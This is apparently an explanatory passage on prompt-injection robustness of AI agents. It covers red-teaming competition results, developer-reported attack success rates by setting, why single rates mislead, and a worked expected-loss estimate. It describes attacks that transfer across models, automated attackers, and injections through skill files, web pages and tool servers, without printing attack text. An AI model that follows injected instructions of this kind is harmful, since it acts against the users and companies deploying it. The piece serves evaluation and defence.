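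The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a way past a strong model can therefore probably use it against many others. But the same attack often failed when repeated on the model it had originally worked on, so one trial per attack is an unreliable test.

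### Later rounds

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter. For the next version, contestants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
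| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference doesn't favour Claude. But Anthropic proposed the original competition and published this comparison. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition's attacks on their own models, which they can use in training. Anthropic says the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had used that model to develop the attacks.

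Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic also held a one-week contest with Gray Swan in which people attacked models without knowing which ones they were. The contest had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than comparable models from other companies, but less well than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, also has sections on Gray Swan's benchmark and a public contest. If more developers publish such results, buyers will be able to compare them.

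### What developers report for each setting

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. The table combines the Opus 5 results with those from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, released in February, and the card for Opus 4.8, released in May. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the share of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
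|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 57.5% | 2.09% / 37.5% |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10% |
| Screen control, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% / 50.0% | 5.11% / 57.1% |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% / 2.1% | 0.08% / 0.8% |
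| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% |

All the models used extended thinking, except Opus 4.6 in the browser test with safeguards.

Anthropic made the coding and browser tests harder between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's much worse results in the table do not show that it is easier to attack. The coding test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Shade could not beat Anthropic's newest models, so Gray Swan replaced it with a stronger version trained against Opus 4.6 and other older models. The zero for Opus 4.6 came from the earlier version.

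The browser test changed even more. Almost no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on the old version. Anthropic then hired professional testers to find new attacks on more complicated websites, and 31.5% of those attempts succeeded against the same model.

Opus 5's perfect browser score depends on auto mode, which combines a scan of incoming text with the approval classifier. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, compared with 9 for the smaller Sonnet 5. The testers originally developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so people who targeted Opus 5 directly might find others. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, a score of zero would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

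Developers also can't make safeguards as strict as possible, because strict ones block harmless text. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its browser safeguards and cut false alarms in real use to a fifteenth of their former level. In the accompanying test of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%), up from one (0.26%). That is probably a good trade, since people tend to switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them.

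#### Other developers

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers publish and found no two alike.

- **OpenAI** reported one result for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors, down from 0.998 for the previous model.
- **Google** claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number.
- **Meta** published results for its protective software, which cut successful attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. It gave no rate for a model in a particular setting.

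If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded. That is the same as Opus 5's rate in a browser, but the two rates aren't comparable because OpenAI used attacks it already knew and Anthropic used new ones in a different setting.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in tests OpenAI has since published, attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when they arrived directly in the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

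The most useful public figures for Gemini come from Gray Swan, whose researchers reran the successful attacks from the competition. Of these, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This supports Google's claim of improvement, though the rate for Gemini 3 Pro was still well above the 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

Buyers also need to know which configuration a figure describes. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's browser rates with safeguards apply to its own products, and that a company building an agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without those safeguards. For that company, the browser rate for Opus 4.8 is closer to 31.5% than 0.5%.

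### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, the attacker's success rate per attempt, *p*, was 0.178. If attempts were independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about one in 10¹⁷, so an attacker with 200 attempts should succeed in every scenario. In the test, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Other tests show the same gap between predicted and measured success.

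| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates because it applies one average rate to scenarios that differ in difficulty. The screen-control test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 of them. Suppose attacks never succeeded in the other three and had a 22.7% success rate in each of the 11. The average over all 14 would still be 17.8%, but no number of attempts would raise the share of scenarios with a successful attack above 78.6%.

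Opus 5 is a more extreme case. Its 0.54% attack success rate in screen control is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13. A company whose agent does similar work to that scenario faces a risk about 14 times the published average, while the average is too high for most of the other tasks in the test.

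With so few scenarios, a single successful attempt can also change the result. Safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt for Opus 4.8 in screen control, but the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic traced the increase to one scenario, which went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

An attacker can spread attempts across many people. If 200 people's agents read the same malicious web page, the attacker gets 200 attempts without writing anything new. These attempts are not independent, because the text is the same each time. Text that works on one agent will probably work on others that use the same model for a similar task.

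### Why a low rate doesn't make a product safe

A success rate describes how a model responded to specific attacks in specific scenarios. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and its coding and browser results support this. Its tests are harsher than real life in some ways, because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and nobody notices the failed attempts. But real attackers can look for situations that no test includes.

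Many attacks on coding products also don't need to deceive a model. For example, some malicious projects start their own tool servers, and some local web pages read private files through an editor's built-in browser. Even a model with a 0% attack success rate would not have prevented these attacks.

The near-zero attack success rates for coding are compatible with the long list of flaws in coding products. The rates measure the model's resistance to injected text, while most of the flaws were in how the host handled files, links and configuration. Better training can lower the rates, but it can't fix those flaws, which require changes to the product.

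Even among attacks that rely on the model, success depends heavily on the attack's form. The skill-file attacks that Yang and colleagues tested usually succeeded, though their measure of success was generous. A skill is supposed to give the agent instructions, so the model has less reason to distrust it than a command in a stranger's email. A low success rate for injected emails or code comments may therefore not predict a low rate for malicious skills.

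Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models, which choose the tests, the settings and which results to publish. Anthropic built its browser test and ran it in its own product. It has also published unfavorable results, including the fall in robustness from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which makes its other figures more believable. It would be unfair to judge Anthropic harshly for the 31.5% while assuming the best of a company that publishes no figure.

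VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own injection tests before deploying an agent, because the buyer's instructions, permissions and data will differ from the vendor's. Such a test would also show whether the host blocks an action after the model follows an injected instruction, which an attack success rate for the model alone doesn't measure.

### A simple estimate of risk

The expected loss from one task can be estimated by multiplying four things:

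1. the chance that the agent meets hostile text during the task;
2. the chance that the model follows it;
3. the chance that nothing then stops the action, such as a sandbox, a classifier or a person;
4. the damage that the agent's privileges allow.

The table applies this to two deployments, and all its numbers are invented for illustration. The terminal agent runs without a sandbox on a laptop that holds the keys for publishing a company's software. The browser agent works in a separate profile with no important logins.

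| | Terminal agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting hostile text | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that the model follows it | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance that nothing stops the action | 50% | 20% |
| Damage | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss per task | $2.50 | $0.05 |

The terminal agent's model is ten times safer and encounters hostile text a tenth as often, yet its expected loss is 50 times higher, almost entirely because of the damage it could do. Over 10,000 tasks a year, the team would have about a 2.5% chance of a million-dollar loss. The average loss of $2.50 per task may not show how serious that risk is for a small company.

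Restricting the terminal agent's access could reduce its expected loss more than switching to a more robust model. With a model ten times more robust, the expected loss would fall to $0.25, still five times that of the browser agent. If the team instead kept the original model and moved the agent to a container with access to one repository, and this reduced the possible damage to $10,000, the loss would fall to $0.025.

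The ranking could also reverse. If the user signed the browser agent in to their email and bank accounts, raising the possible damage to $50,000, its expected loss would be $5 per task, twice that of the original terminal agent.

The first number, how often hostile text reaches an agent in ordinary use, is the hardest to find because there is little evidence on it. Success rates cover only cases where the text has already reached the agent. The first number also depends on the others, because attackers are more likely to target agents that hold something valuable.

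For flaws in the host that don't involve the model, the second number is 100%. A team that applies a model's low attack success rate to these flaws would underestimate the risk.
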